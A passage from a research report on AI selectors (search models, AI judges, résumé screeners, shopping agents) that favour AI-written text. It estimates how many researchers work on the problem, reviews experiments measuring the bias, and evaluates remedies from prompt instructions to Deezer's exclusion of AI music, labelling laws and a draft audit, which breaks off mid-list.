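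The count covers 34 papers from 2023 to September 2026, made up of Žatuchin's 21, seven more from the reading list and six others. It excludes surveys, published letters and code.

| Subject | Papers | Propose or test a fix | Fix known to be in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and retrieval | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| AI judges | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether models recognise their own text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices between descriptions of products, papers and films | 2 | 0 | 0 |
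| Hiring | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 7 | 0 |

Most of the existing work is measurement. Some of the papers on judges find that models show little or no preference for their own output after controlling for quality. These papers still count as effort, because they help later researchers decide where not to look.

Work on fixes is concentrated in retrieval. Dai et al. add a constraint to a search model's training, *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) does something similar for image search, and Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, test one method during training and another after it. Papers often test a fix without highlighting it, so the true number may be nearer ten than seven.

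No fix from these papers is known to run in a live search engine, AI judge or hiring product. The closest link is that one of Huang's co-authors works at Baidu, which operates a large search engine. A company could have corrected its own system without announcing it, so the zeros in the table reflect only public information.

Hiring has the least coverage, with only one paper in the set, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), which simulates résumé screening. Cultural material is also rare. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) has AI models judge literary texts, one experiment uses film summaries, and two papers examine images and videos. Almost nothing in the set tests the situation of the literary agent who lets a model shortlist hotel novels.

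Converting the 34 papers to FTEs requires an annual rate and an allowance for papers the count missed. Thirteen date from 2025 and 13 from the first nine months of 2026, so the 2026 rate is about 17 a year.

A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations can also estimate how many papers the count misses. Ecologists trap animals, mark and release them, trap again, and estimate the whole population from the share of marked animals in the second catch. Here, Žatuchin's list and the list by Dai and colleagues can serve as the two catches. For the years up to 2025, Žatuchin's list has 11 relevant papers, the list by Dai and colleagues has nine, and two papers appear on both. If each list were a random sample of the same literature, there would be about 11 × 9 / 2, or 50, papers for those years, compared with the 21 in the count.

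The estimate of 50 papers is probably too high. Žatuchin concentrates on judges and Dai and colleagues on retrieval, so their lists probably overlap less than random samples would, which raises the estimate. It can still serve as an upper bound, at about 2.4 times the number of papers found.

The low estimate is therefore 13 papers at 0.4 person-years each, or 5 FTEs. The high estimate is 17 papers, multiplied by 2.4 and by 1.1 person-years per paper, or 45 FTEs. Between 7 and 10 of the 34 papers include a fix, so mitigation work amounts to 1 to 13 FTEs, even if all the time spent on those papers went into the fix.

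"Almost no one" is therefore wrong for measurement, where several groups publish every month or so, but about right for mitigation. A researcher who wants to show again that search models can favour AI text would be adding to work that includes *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), among others. An engineer who wanted to put a tested fix into a working selector might be the only person doing so.

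Some work exploits machine preference instead of reducing it. Wu and colleagues, whom Žatuchin cites, learn which features generative search engines prefer and how to adapt web pages to them. Žatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and discloses that his question bears on its business. If all models have the same preferences, one model-friendly text will work for every engine. Firms that help sellers exploit machine preference have paying customers, which the people trying to reduce it mostly lack.

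No known regulator, funder or campaign names machine preference in its remit. The nearest regulators supervise selectors for other reasons. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, so an employer could pass even if its software always preferred résumés polished by a chatbot. The nearest public institution is the State Key Laboratory of AI Safety at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where most of Huang's co-authors work. A count of only Western AI safety organisations would miss it, along with most of the retrieval research.

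### Gradual disempowerment as a whole

A few groups study the larger problem of people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture together. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* names four organisations where someone might do relevant research. They are Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving, Rethink Priorities and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the work on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The September 2025 tally lists 33 FTEs in total for these four, but all of them also work on other things, and Coefficient Giving is mainly a funder.

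Academics outside the four, such as the paper's other authors, account for some of the difference. A fair guess seems to be 5 to 30 FTEs. Culture is only one of the three systems they study, so perhaps 2 to 10 of those FTEs go to cultural drift. Some of these people may already be counted, since Kulveit also co-authored the experiment on products, papers and films.

80,000 Hours says that the best interventions are unclear and guesses that more research is the best way to help. The field is therefore small partly because nobody yet knows what more people in it should do. This is less encouraging than if a tested fix existed and nobody was using it.

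### The counts together

All figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs) for late 2026, and the ranges are meant to be wide enough that a true value outside them would be surprising.

| Field | Broad field | Work aimed at the driver | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent bias | 200–1,100 | 5–200 | Both guesses; a sample of 51 titles informs the discount |
| Commercial pressure: researchers | 2,000–20,000, mostly working to hold attention | 50–300 | Both guesses |
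| Commercial pressure: EU and UK regulators | 400–1,000 | 20–100 | Both guesses |
| Goal-directed influence | 700–2,000 | 65–200 | Broad figure rests on a 2025 tally; discount is a guess |
| Machine preference: all research | not estimated | 5–45 | Counted papers; guessed time per paper |
| Machine preference: fixes only | not estimated | 1–13 | Counted papers; guessed time per paper |
| Gradual disempowerment, all three systems | 33 at four organisations | 5–30 | Broad figure from the 2025 tally; the rest a guess |

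When a range spans a factor of ten or more, its ordinary average is too close to the top, so the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the low and high figures) is a better single number. It gives about 4 FTEs for fixes to machine preference, 30 for convergent bias, 115 for goal-directed influence and 170 for commercial pressure, including its regulators. If fixing machine preference and reducing commercial pressure were equally large and tractable problems, the marginal-value formula would make one more person on the first worth about 40 times as much as one more on the second. That is the largest gap among the four, but it is still less than the hundredfold difference at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident in a ranking.

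Someone could replace several of the guesses with little work. One person could sort a random sample of 1,000 abstracts from FAccT and the language-processing conferences in a few weeks. If 5% of them dealt with sameness between models, the true share would probably lie between about 3.5% and 6.5%, a much narrower range than the present 2% to 10%. Ofcom is subject to freedom-of-information law, so a written request could establish how many of its staff examine recommenders. It is harder to find out how many people inside AI companies work on varied output or have already corrected a selector, because only the companies know.

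## How strongly AI selectors prefer AI-made content

Hardly anyone is working on ways to correct AI selectors' preference for AI-made content. This work is a good use of the next grant only if the preference is large and is a bias, since a model might select AI-written text because it is better.

To allow for this, researchers compare a selector's choices with those of people who judge the same pairs of texts without knowing who wrote them:

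machine preference = share of pairs where the selector picks the AI text − share where people pick it

If a selector picks the AI text 70% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, machine preference is 10 percentage points. A selector that nearly always picks AI text would still score zero if people picked it equally often.

### Products, papers and films

The best-known test is in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). It used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written shop listing, abstract or Wikipedia plot summary. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then described the same items.

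For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a plain list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list and the title. For papers, they received the full text without its abstract, plus a word limit, because without one they wrote abstracts two or three times as long as the human ones. For films, they received only the title and year and wrote the summaries from memory, so the human and AI versions may differ in content as well as style.

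The same five models then acted as selectors. Each saw a human-written and an AI-written text about the same item and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. The models judged every pair twice, with the order swapped. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also judged the texts written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text | Gap (points) |
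|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

For products, people preferred the shop's own text about two times in three, while the models chose GPT-4's version nine times in ten. For papers and films, people tended to like GPT-4's text too, which accounts for part of the models' preference there.

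Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary. Only six people judged each kind of item, so one person with unusual tastes could move the average by several points. That would hardly matter for products, but it could for papers and films.

How undecided answers are counted also affects the measured gap between people and models. People could say they had no preference, but the models had to choose. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included undecided answers in the total when it calculated how often people chose AI text. Leaving them out raises the rate at which people chose GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%. If the published version used the same method, its gaps for papers are about five points too wide.

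These percentages show how consistently a selector favours AI text, not how strongly. Both descriptions were of the same product, so little besides the wording could decide the choice. A selector could score 89% whether it used prose style only to break ties or would pay double for a product with a better-written listing.

### How the order of the options hides a preference

Many models favour whichever option comes first. In the published runs, Llama chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film just as often. Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring the human or the AI writer overall, but it also hides part of any real preference.

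Suppose a selector picks the first option in 80% of trials, regardless of content. In the other 20%, it chooses by content and picks the AI text 90% of the time. If the AI text comes first in half of the trials, it wins 40% of all trials by position and another 18% by content. Its measured share is then 58%, although the selector picks it 90% of the time when choosing by content.

Žatuchin checked how much this matters by reanalyzing the study's public data, where some runs record which position the selector chose. Option order decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Removing those items changed the share of choices that went to the AI text, for a given writer and selector, by 14.5 percentage points on average and 42 at most. For example, Llama picked its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time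 among items where it made the same choice in both orders.

The higher figure may not represent all items, because it excludes those decided by order and keeps only those on which the selector had a clear preference. Still, the published shares for selectors that strongly favor one position are probably too close to 50%.

### Whether each model prefers its own writing

A model might have an own-model premium, an extra preference for its own text beyond a general preference for AI-made text. If every model had one, an author choosing a chatbot to polish her pitch would need to know which company's model her literary agent used.

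The five writers in the experiment were also the five selectors, so each kind of item gives a grid of 25 combinations. Žatuchin described each cell of the grid like this:

share choosing the AI text = average + writer's effect + selector's effect + own-model premium (only where writer and selector are the same model)

In a complete grid, the premium is the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products, those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films. For all three combined, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

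He then recalculated the combined premium under all 120 possible ways of matching selectors to writers. Seventeen produced a premium at least as large, so chance could easily explain the result. The design would have detected a 5-point premium 97% of the time, but it can't rule out a premium of 2 or 3 points. Either way, the premium is small compared with the gaps of 37 and 53 points for products.

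The cell is the right unit to count because the cells differ by much more than random variation between single choices would produce. Counting each of the 21,828 valid choices as separate evidence would have made the premium look highly significant. Žatuchin is the sole author of this preprint, and his company has a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can repeat the calculation. His rebuilt shares match the published ones in all 75 cells.

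Other experiments have found an own-model premium, but most of them tested something different. Žatuchin applied the same method to results from Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model, and found a premium of 14.8 points. However, a passage written by a model repeats claims the model would already make, so the model may have relied on its own passages because they agreed with it. He also cites Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 AI judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

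The product, paper and film data show that the models share a preference for AI-made content, so a literary agency can't avoid the problem by switching to another company's model.

### Résumés

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang ran a larger experiment on a single kind of text, using 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before chatbots were in wide use. Models rewrote only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models then compared its own summary with the applicant's, shown in random order, and picked the one it judged stronger.

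The main result is that the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward AI summaries, after statistical controls for quality. This bias is the probability of choosing the AI summary minus the probability of choosing the human one. Since the two probabilities add up to 100%, the models chose the AI summary about 84% to 91% of the time, close to the 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions.

Smaller models showed much less bias. On the same conversion, Mistral-7B chose its own summary 64% of the time and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did so 56% of the time, while the smallest Llama showed no significant preference for its own. Similarly, in the 2024 version of the product study, a small Qwen model chose AI text between 50% and 56% of the time. Models' preference for AI text may therefore grow with their size.

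The quality controls cover features such as length, vocabulary, tone and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé, which capture quality only roughly. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore also paid 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written each one. Three people judged each comparison, with 30 pairs apiece. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the people thought the applicant's was better.

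According to the abstract, models prefer their own résumés both to human ones and to those of other models, but the results support only the preference over human ones. After the controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two rivals by 12 and 15.5 points. Llama showed little preference for its own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's. When human judgements were used as the standard for quality, none of these preferences between models was statistically significant. The "self-preference" in the paper's title is mostly a preference for AI-written text in general, because comparing a model's own text with a person's can't show whether the model would prefer another model's text just as strongly.

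To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The model picked four résumés from a pool of ten, in which five candidates each appeared once with a human-written summary and once with an AI-written one. Résumés with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest differences in fields such as sales and accounting. Real recruiters rarely see two applicants with identical careers, so wording would probably affect fewer decisions in practice.

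Xu, Li and Jiang also had models improve the applicants' existing summaries instead of writing new ones. Most selectors still favoured the versions they had edited, but the preference was generally smaller. This test is the closest match to an author asking a chatbot to polish her pitch.

### Search engines

Dai et al. named source bias and found it in dense retrievers, search models that turn a question and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in a collection without changing its meaning, then put both versions in one pool so the search could return either.

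The usual measure compares how well the retriever ranks the right passage in its human version and in its AI version:

relative difference = (human score − AI score) ÷ average of the two scores × 100

A negative number means the retriever favours AI text. For example, Contriever scored 24.0 for human text and 31.0 for AI text when only the top result counted. The difference of −7 divided by the average of 27.5 gives −25.5%.

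Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original finding with four retrievers and two collections, one of scientific claims and one of general questions. All eight results favoured AI text, by between 7 and 52 on this scale. But all four retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, a large, commonly used set of search questions, so that training might have caused the preference.

They therefore tested retrievers from before this stage. Contriever favoured human text on both collections, by 19.9 and 17.7, but after training on MS MARCO it favoured AI text by 25.5 and 22.6. Training on the collections themselves could push it in either direction. It favoured human text by 96.4 after training on the human passages in the general-question collection, and AI text by 49.7 after training on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages. Developers who train search models on a web that contains more and more AI text may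 be teaching those models to favour it.

The claim that MS MARCO training "consistently" moves retrievers towards AI text is too strong. After training, seven of the eight retriever-collection combinations favoured AI text at the top rank, but three of the eight had favoured it more strongly before training. Some figures also rest on very few questions. One retriever scored −75.9 because it placed the correct AI passage first for about 20 of 300 questions and the correct human passage first for about 9.

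### Predictable wording, training data or real quality

A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its text tends to be easy for other models to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If selectors wrongly rate predictable text as more relevant or better, they will favour AI text whichever model wrote it. This would explain why different selectors share the preference.

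Predictability doesn't seem to drive the bias toward AI-made content in search, but it looks like a stronger explanation for AI judges. Xion and Nejdl checked whether retrievers gave a higher relevance score to the version of a passage they found more predictable. The retrievers did so about half the time or less, and Contriever did so only 42% of the time on scientific claims. The measurements of predictability may be poor, though, because the test attached a standard word-prediction layer to a retriever that had since been trained on a different task. For AI judges, Žatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to predictable text, regardless of its author.

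Contriever's reversal shows that training data matters for retrievers. Neither the product study nor the résumé study compared chat models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That comparison would show whether the preference comes from imitating text or from the later stages, in which developers reward certain kinds of answers.

AI text might also be better. In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggested that human descriptions, especially amateur ones, might look less polished even when their substance was equal. He doubted that the models were responding to an author's identity, since the prompt didn't name the author, and thought they might just prefer certain features of style. He also argued that if models have learned what effective communication looks like, their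 preference could be a sign of efficiency.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts wrote most of the human texts, since shops often hire professionals and scientists write their abstracts carefully. They accepted that style could explain the AI preference, but said the harm to people would be the same. Their main point was that the comparison with human judges already accounts for any quality that people can see. They were worried about text that only AI systems find effective.

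This reply is convincing for products. The prose in a toaster listing isn't part of the toaster, so a selector that chooses based on the prose has made a mistake. The reply is less convincing for culture, because the style of a pitch is evidence about the novel, just as the style of an abstract is evidence about the paper. This difficulty doesn't arise when answers can be checked. Žatuchin cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that most of the preference strong AI judges show for their own answers to verifiable questions is justified, because the answers are right. A novel can't be checked this way, so human judgement is the only standard available, and the result depends on whose judgement researchers collect.

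Yu also asked whether to correct the bias or give more people access to AI writing tools. Wider access would put applicants and authors on a more equal footing, but it would also push more writing through the same few models, which could make convergent bias worse.

### The tests that matter most for culture

All the choice experiments on products, papers, films and résumés used models from 2024 or earlier, the most recent being Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, both released that December. The preference might be stronger in today's larger models, or developers might have trained it away. The cheapest useful test would be to repeat the product experiment with current models.

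Adding models to such a test should come before adding trials. Žatuchin calculates that five models with 3,000 trials for each combination would detect an own-model premium of 5 points 85% of the time, and that eight models with only 200 trials each would do as well. Including several models from each company would also show whether selectors favour their own maker's products, which a grid with a single pair from one company can't show.

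Live AI search and shopping are harder to study. The closest evidence concerns generative search engines, which read web pages and write an answer from them. Žatuchin reports that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the preference rules that Wu and colleagues learned from such engines. This supports the idea of a shared taste, but it doesn't measure whether the engines choose AI-made pages more often than people would.

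A shopping agent also sees prices, reviews and delivery times, and any of these might outweigh the wording of a description. Researchers could measure the strength of the preference by gradually lowering the price of the product with the human description until the agent chose it. If a 1% discount were enough, the 53-point gap would matter mainly for near-identical goods, but if it took 20%, sellers who write their own listings would be losing a lot of money. The same method would work for an agent's shortlist of book pitches, using editors' existing ratings of the books in place of prices.

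The human side of the comparison needs the most work, because the figures for products, papers and films all depend on thirteen research assistants, none of whom was choosing something to buy or read. A study of machine preference in publishing should use as its human judges the literary agents, editors and readers whose choices a selector would replace.

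## Remedies for AI selectors' preference for AI-made content

A remedy for machine preference works if it makes a selector pick AI text about as often as people who judge the same pairs blind. Measuring the gap between the two rates answers the first of the five questions for every remedy here, although papers on search models use their own scales. The answers to the other four depend on who acts. Developers can change how a selector judges, platforms can keep AI-made items away from it, and lawmakers and certifiers can make an item's origin visible.

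### Telling the selector to ignore authorship

The simplest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested telling résumé-screening models to judge only a résumé's content, and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also tested having the main selector vote with two small Llama models that hardly favour AI text. The table shows how often each selector chose its own AI-written summary over the applicant's.

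| Selector | No remedy | Instruction | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 62% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 79% | 67% |

The starting figures come from a version of the study in which the bias was slightly higher than the 67% to 82% given earlier. Its claim that simple measures cut the bias by more than half is true of the vote for all three models, but true of the instruction only for Llama.

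Much of the vote's effect could be noise. If the two small models chose at random, they would both pick the AI summary a quarter of the time and both pick the human one a quarter of the time. The large model would decide the remaining half, so the vote would cut bias by 50%. The measured cuts were 56% to 69%. A panel that chooses partly at random treats AI and human text more equally, but it is also worse at finding the best candidate, and the study gives no accuracy figures for either remedy.

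Xu, Li and Jiang expected the instruction to work because they think models favour text they recognise as their own. Žatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. The instruction may instead work by making a model pay less attention to polish. It matters which explanation is right because the experiment tested the remedies only on summaries the selector itself had written, while a literary agent will receive pitches written by many companies' chatbots.

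Still, an agent or employer can add the sentence today without asking the model's maker. Doing so could backfire if they then trust the shortlist more than a 74% preference justifies.

### Correcting what search models learned

Only a search engine's developer can change how it ranks pages, and researchers have tested three ways to do it. The first assumes that search models overrate predictable wording. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) estimates how much a retriever's score depends on predictability from just 128 human passages and their AI rewrites, then subtracts that part from every score:

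corrected score = original score − (effect of perplexity × the passage's perplexity)

The correction weakened the bias toward AI text but often went too far. On the relative-difference scale, where negative numbers mean a preference for AI text, the TAS-B retriever went from −73 to −37 on a collection about COVID-19. On a collection of scientific papers, all six retrievers favoured human text after the correction, with scores between 1 and 32, and four had a larger bias than before. Ranking quality usually fell by less than 2 points out of 100, though one model lost almost 8 on the COVID-19 collection.

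An overshoot like this is unsurprising if predictability is a poor guide to what retrievers prefer, as Xion and Nejdl found. Huang and colleagues look for the cause of the preference in the training data instead. A search model learns from questions paired with one relevant passage and several irrelevant ones. The relevant passages tend to be better edited, so the model learns to treat polish as a sign of relevance, which favors polished AI text. Their remedy is to use the relevant answers to other questions as the irrelevant passages. These are just as polished, so polish no longer helps the model identify the relevant passage.

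Averaged over 14 collections, this reduced the preference for AI text by about three quarters compared with standard training. But in that average, a bias towards human text in one collection can cancel a bias towards AI text in another. The size of the bias, regardless of direction, fell by about half across three repeated training runs. Ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.493 to 0.475 on average. It fell much more on one set of web questions, from 0.71 to 0.64, but improved on a few collections.

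Huang and colleagues' other remedy needs no retraining. A retriever represents each passage as a list of numbers, and in most collections an AI rewrite's numbers differ from its human original's in a similar way. They average this difference over 1,100 pairs and remove it from every passage. Depending on the retriever, 13% to 68% of the bias remained. In a direct comparison on five retrievers and five collections, this method left 51% of the bias, while the correction for predictable wording left 65%. Removing the average difference also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases when a newer model, Qwen3-32B, had written the AI passages. They report how much the training change worsens ranking but give no such figure for this method, so a search company would need to measure that first.

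### Rewriting both texts in one style

If a selector favours the style of AI prose, a developer can rewrite both texts in the same style before the selector chooses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried this with AI judges. Rewriting the answers in a humorous style cut one large model's self-preference score from 2.0% to 1.2%, and a smaller model's from 8.4% to 5.9%. Some preference remained, possibly because the judges also favoured the content of their own answers.

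This would suit a shopping assistant but not a literary agent, who needs to see how the author writes. It would also put even more prose through a chatbot.

A more technical method changes the judge's internal activity while it reads. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) finds a pattern in a model's activations linked to self-preference and shifts the model away from it. In tests on news summaries, this reversed up to 97% of the choices in which a judge had wrongly favoured its own text, and it worked better than prompting or further training. But a panel of other AI models decided which choices were wrong. If models from different companies share a preference for AI prose, the panel has it too, and the corrected judge could agree with the panel every time and still disagree with human readers.

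### Would developers use these fixes?

The best of these methods remove roughly half the bias, mostly on older models, which is enough to justify a field trial. No live product is known to use them, probably more because of incentives than difficulty. Search companies want relevant results, but they would have to notice the bias first, and few users will complain about a good human-written page they never saw.

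Google set a precedent for acting against low-quality text in 2011, when it changed its search ranking to demote "content farms", sites that mass-produced shallow articles. It said the change noticeably affected about 12% of US searches. Google had a commercial reason to act, because users could see that the results were getting worse. AI selectors' preference for AI-made content is harder to see, so developers may not act on it without an outside test.

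A penalty on predictable wording would also lower the rank of predictable human writing, such as some medical abstracts and some prose by people working in a second language. Once sellers knew about the penalty, they could avoid it by asking a chatbot for less predictable wording.

### Withholding AI-made items from recommendation

A platform can bypass the selector's preference by never recommending AI-made items. Deezer, a French music-streaming service, has done this since 2025. Its software detects tracks made entirely by generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer tags these tracks and keeps them out of automatic recommendations and editors' playlists.

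Deezer says it has excluded more than 42 million tracks, according to Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Its earlier figures roughly support this. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* gives 13.4 million AI tracks for 2025, then 75,000 a day in April 2026 and nearly 90,000 a day in June. At those rates the total would have reached 35 to 39 million by mid-October, so 42 million is plausible if daily uploads kept growing.

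AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads to Deezer on peak days in June, but only 1% to 3% of all streams. Up to 85% of the streams they received in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly bots playing songs to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still about 85%, real listening to AI tracks is around 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* attributes AI tracks' low share of streams to Deezer's exclusion of them from recommendations. The exclusion may well have helped, but most new songs by people also get few plays, and these figures include no comparison with listeners who are still recommended AI tracks. Deezer could measure the effect by restoring those recommendations for a small random group.

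Even with exclusion, AI-made music can still reach listeners by other routes. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer's internal data suggest that 57% of people do have some. The company plans to offer a switch before the end of 2026 that also hides AI tracks from a user's searches.

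Exclusion is a crude remedy for machine preference. Nobody has shown that Deezer's recommender favoured AI music in the first place, and the rule sets the AI share of recommendations to zero, whatever listeners would have chosen. In an earlier Ipsos survey, 97% of people couldn't tell AI tracks from human ones. The best argument for exclusion is that people may object to AI music even if they can't hear the difference. In the newer survey, 80% wanted labels and 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts. Wanting a label is different from wanting a ban, so the switch matches these answers better than a blanket rule.

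Detector errors would matter at this scale. In April, AI tracks were 44% of uploads, which leaves about 95,000 other tracks a day. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of those, 950 human tracks would disappear from recommendations daily, compared with about ten at an error rate of 0.01%. The rule also gives musicians a reason to hide their use of AI. A *Rolling Stone* investigation cited by The Decoder found that top producers already use generators quietly, for fear of a backlash.

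Other services have mostly copied the tags. According to Music Business Worldwide, TIDAL set out a policy in June 2026 to tag fully AI-generated music and pay it no royalties, and Qobuz and Apple Music introduced tags earlier in the year. Apple relies on labels and distributors to declare AI tracks. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went further than Deezer and banned AI music. By contrast, Spotify's co-president said in November 2024 that people should be able to listen to legally made AI music, according to Engadget's *Deezer reports 18 percent of the music uploaded to its service*. The record industry's trade bodies, the RIAA and IFPI, now want two voluntary labels, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted".

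Incentives help explain the difference between music and books. Streaming services usually pay artists from a shared pool, so fraudulent AI tracks take money from musicians the service needs to keep. An online bookshop that earns a commission on every sale has less reason to hide AI-made novels, which would also be harder to detect than AI-made music.

### Provenance labels in law

Provenance labels give readers, platforms and auditors information they can act on, but labels alone don't change AI selectors. The EU and China both require such labels but place the duty on different parties.

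Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule exempts tools that help with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user wrote, so a pitch that a chatbot only polished may carry no mark.

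The EU requires visible disclosure in fewer cases. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must say so. AI-written text needs a notice only if it informs the public about matters of public interest and nobody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. A publisher can therefore sell an AI-written hotel novel without telling its readers.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-made content and hidden marks in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these marks and tell users whether an item is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be. The measures require more of platforms than the EU rule does, because platforms must look for unlabelled material as well as pass on existing labels.

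Both systems are weakest on text. Copying a paragraph into a plain document removes its metadata, and paraphrasing weakens a watermark hidden in the choice of words. Platforms then have to rely on detectors, which can make serious mistakes. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors, which on average flagged 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Today's detectors may be much better, but a platform should still know its detector's error rate for different groups of writers before it labels anyone's writing.

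### Certificates for human-made work

Certificates mark the human-made items instead. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, though they may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. The scheme relies on authors' honesty, because a certifier has little to inspect except drafts and notes, which a chatbot can also produce.

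If only some AI-made items carry a label, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are human-made. Certificates of human authorship avoid this problem because a book without one is still of unknown origin. A shop could also use certificates to check whether its recommender undervalues certified books. However, human authors have to register, and those who have never heard of the scheme may lose out.

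### How people and models react to labels

Labels strongly affect which text people choose, whether or not the labels are accurate. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from online workers who compared a human text with an AI text. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often each group preferred the text that was actually human-written.

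| Task | No label | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text and guessed its origin no better than chance in two of the three tasks. True labels raised preference for the human text by about 15 or 16 points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 21 points. A human author could lose roughly that much when a detector mislabels the work. Participants always saw the two labels side by side, though, so a single label on a shop page might have less effect.

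The texts hadn't changed, so the higher score under true labels reflects a change in how people judged them, not a correction of machine preference. Some readers care who wrote a story and would endorse that judgement. Others may assume that AI writing is worse.

Evidence on models is more limited. Žatuchin cites work by Chae and colleagues, who found that telling a model judge it had written a text was enough to change its scores. A visible label could therefore add a new bias to a selector instead of removing the old one. Developers can hide the label from the model and show it only to people, or they can test the selector with true and swapped labels, as Zhu and colleagues did with their workers.

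### Why competition rules fit badly

Existing rules against self-preferencing might offer a model for regulating AI selectors. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products and services over rivals' similar ones in rankings. In 2017, before the Act, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results.

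Machine preference differs from a platform favouring its own products. A shopping assistant may prefer a listing because a chatbot wrote it, no matter who sells the product or which company made the chatbot. In the data from the product, paper and film experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's writing slightly less often than Žatuchin's model predicted, but the difference of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. A regulator who compared how a platform treated its own products and its rivals' would miss this preference, even though it would put sellers who write their own listings at a disadvantage.

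The question isn't fully settled, because that experiment included only one pair of models from the same company. Žatuchin cites two studies, by Awuni and colleagues and by Philipp and colleagues, in which AI judges favoured related models by about 3 to 12 points. If the same happened in live shopping, the effect might interest a competition authority. Even then, the Digital Markets Act's test depends on who owns the product, and a listing that a seller wrote with Google's chatbot still belongs to the seller. A duty to compare selectors with people would address the problem more directly.

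### A minimal audit

Xu, Li and Jiang suggest adding this kind of bias to outside audits of hiring software. An audit for any selector could be quite small. For a literary agency's shortlisting tool, it could work like this:

1. Collect 400 pitches that people wrote without AI. Ask chatbots from two companies to polish 200 each, keeping the facts and the length the same.
2. Show every pair to the selector in both orders, using the agency's real prompt. This gives 800 choices.
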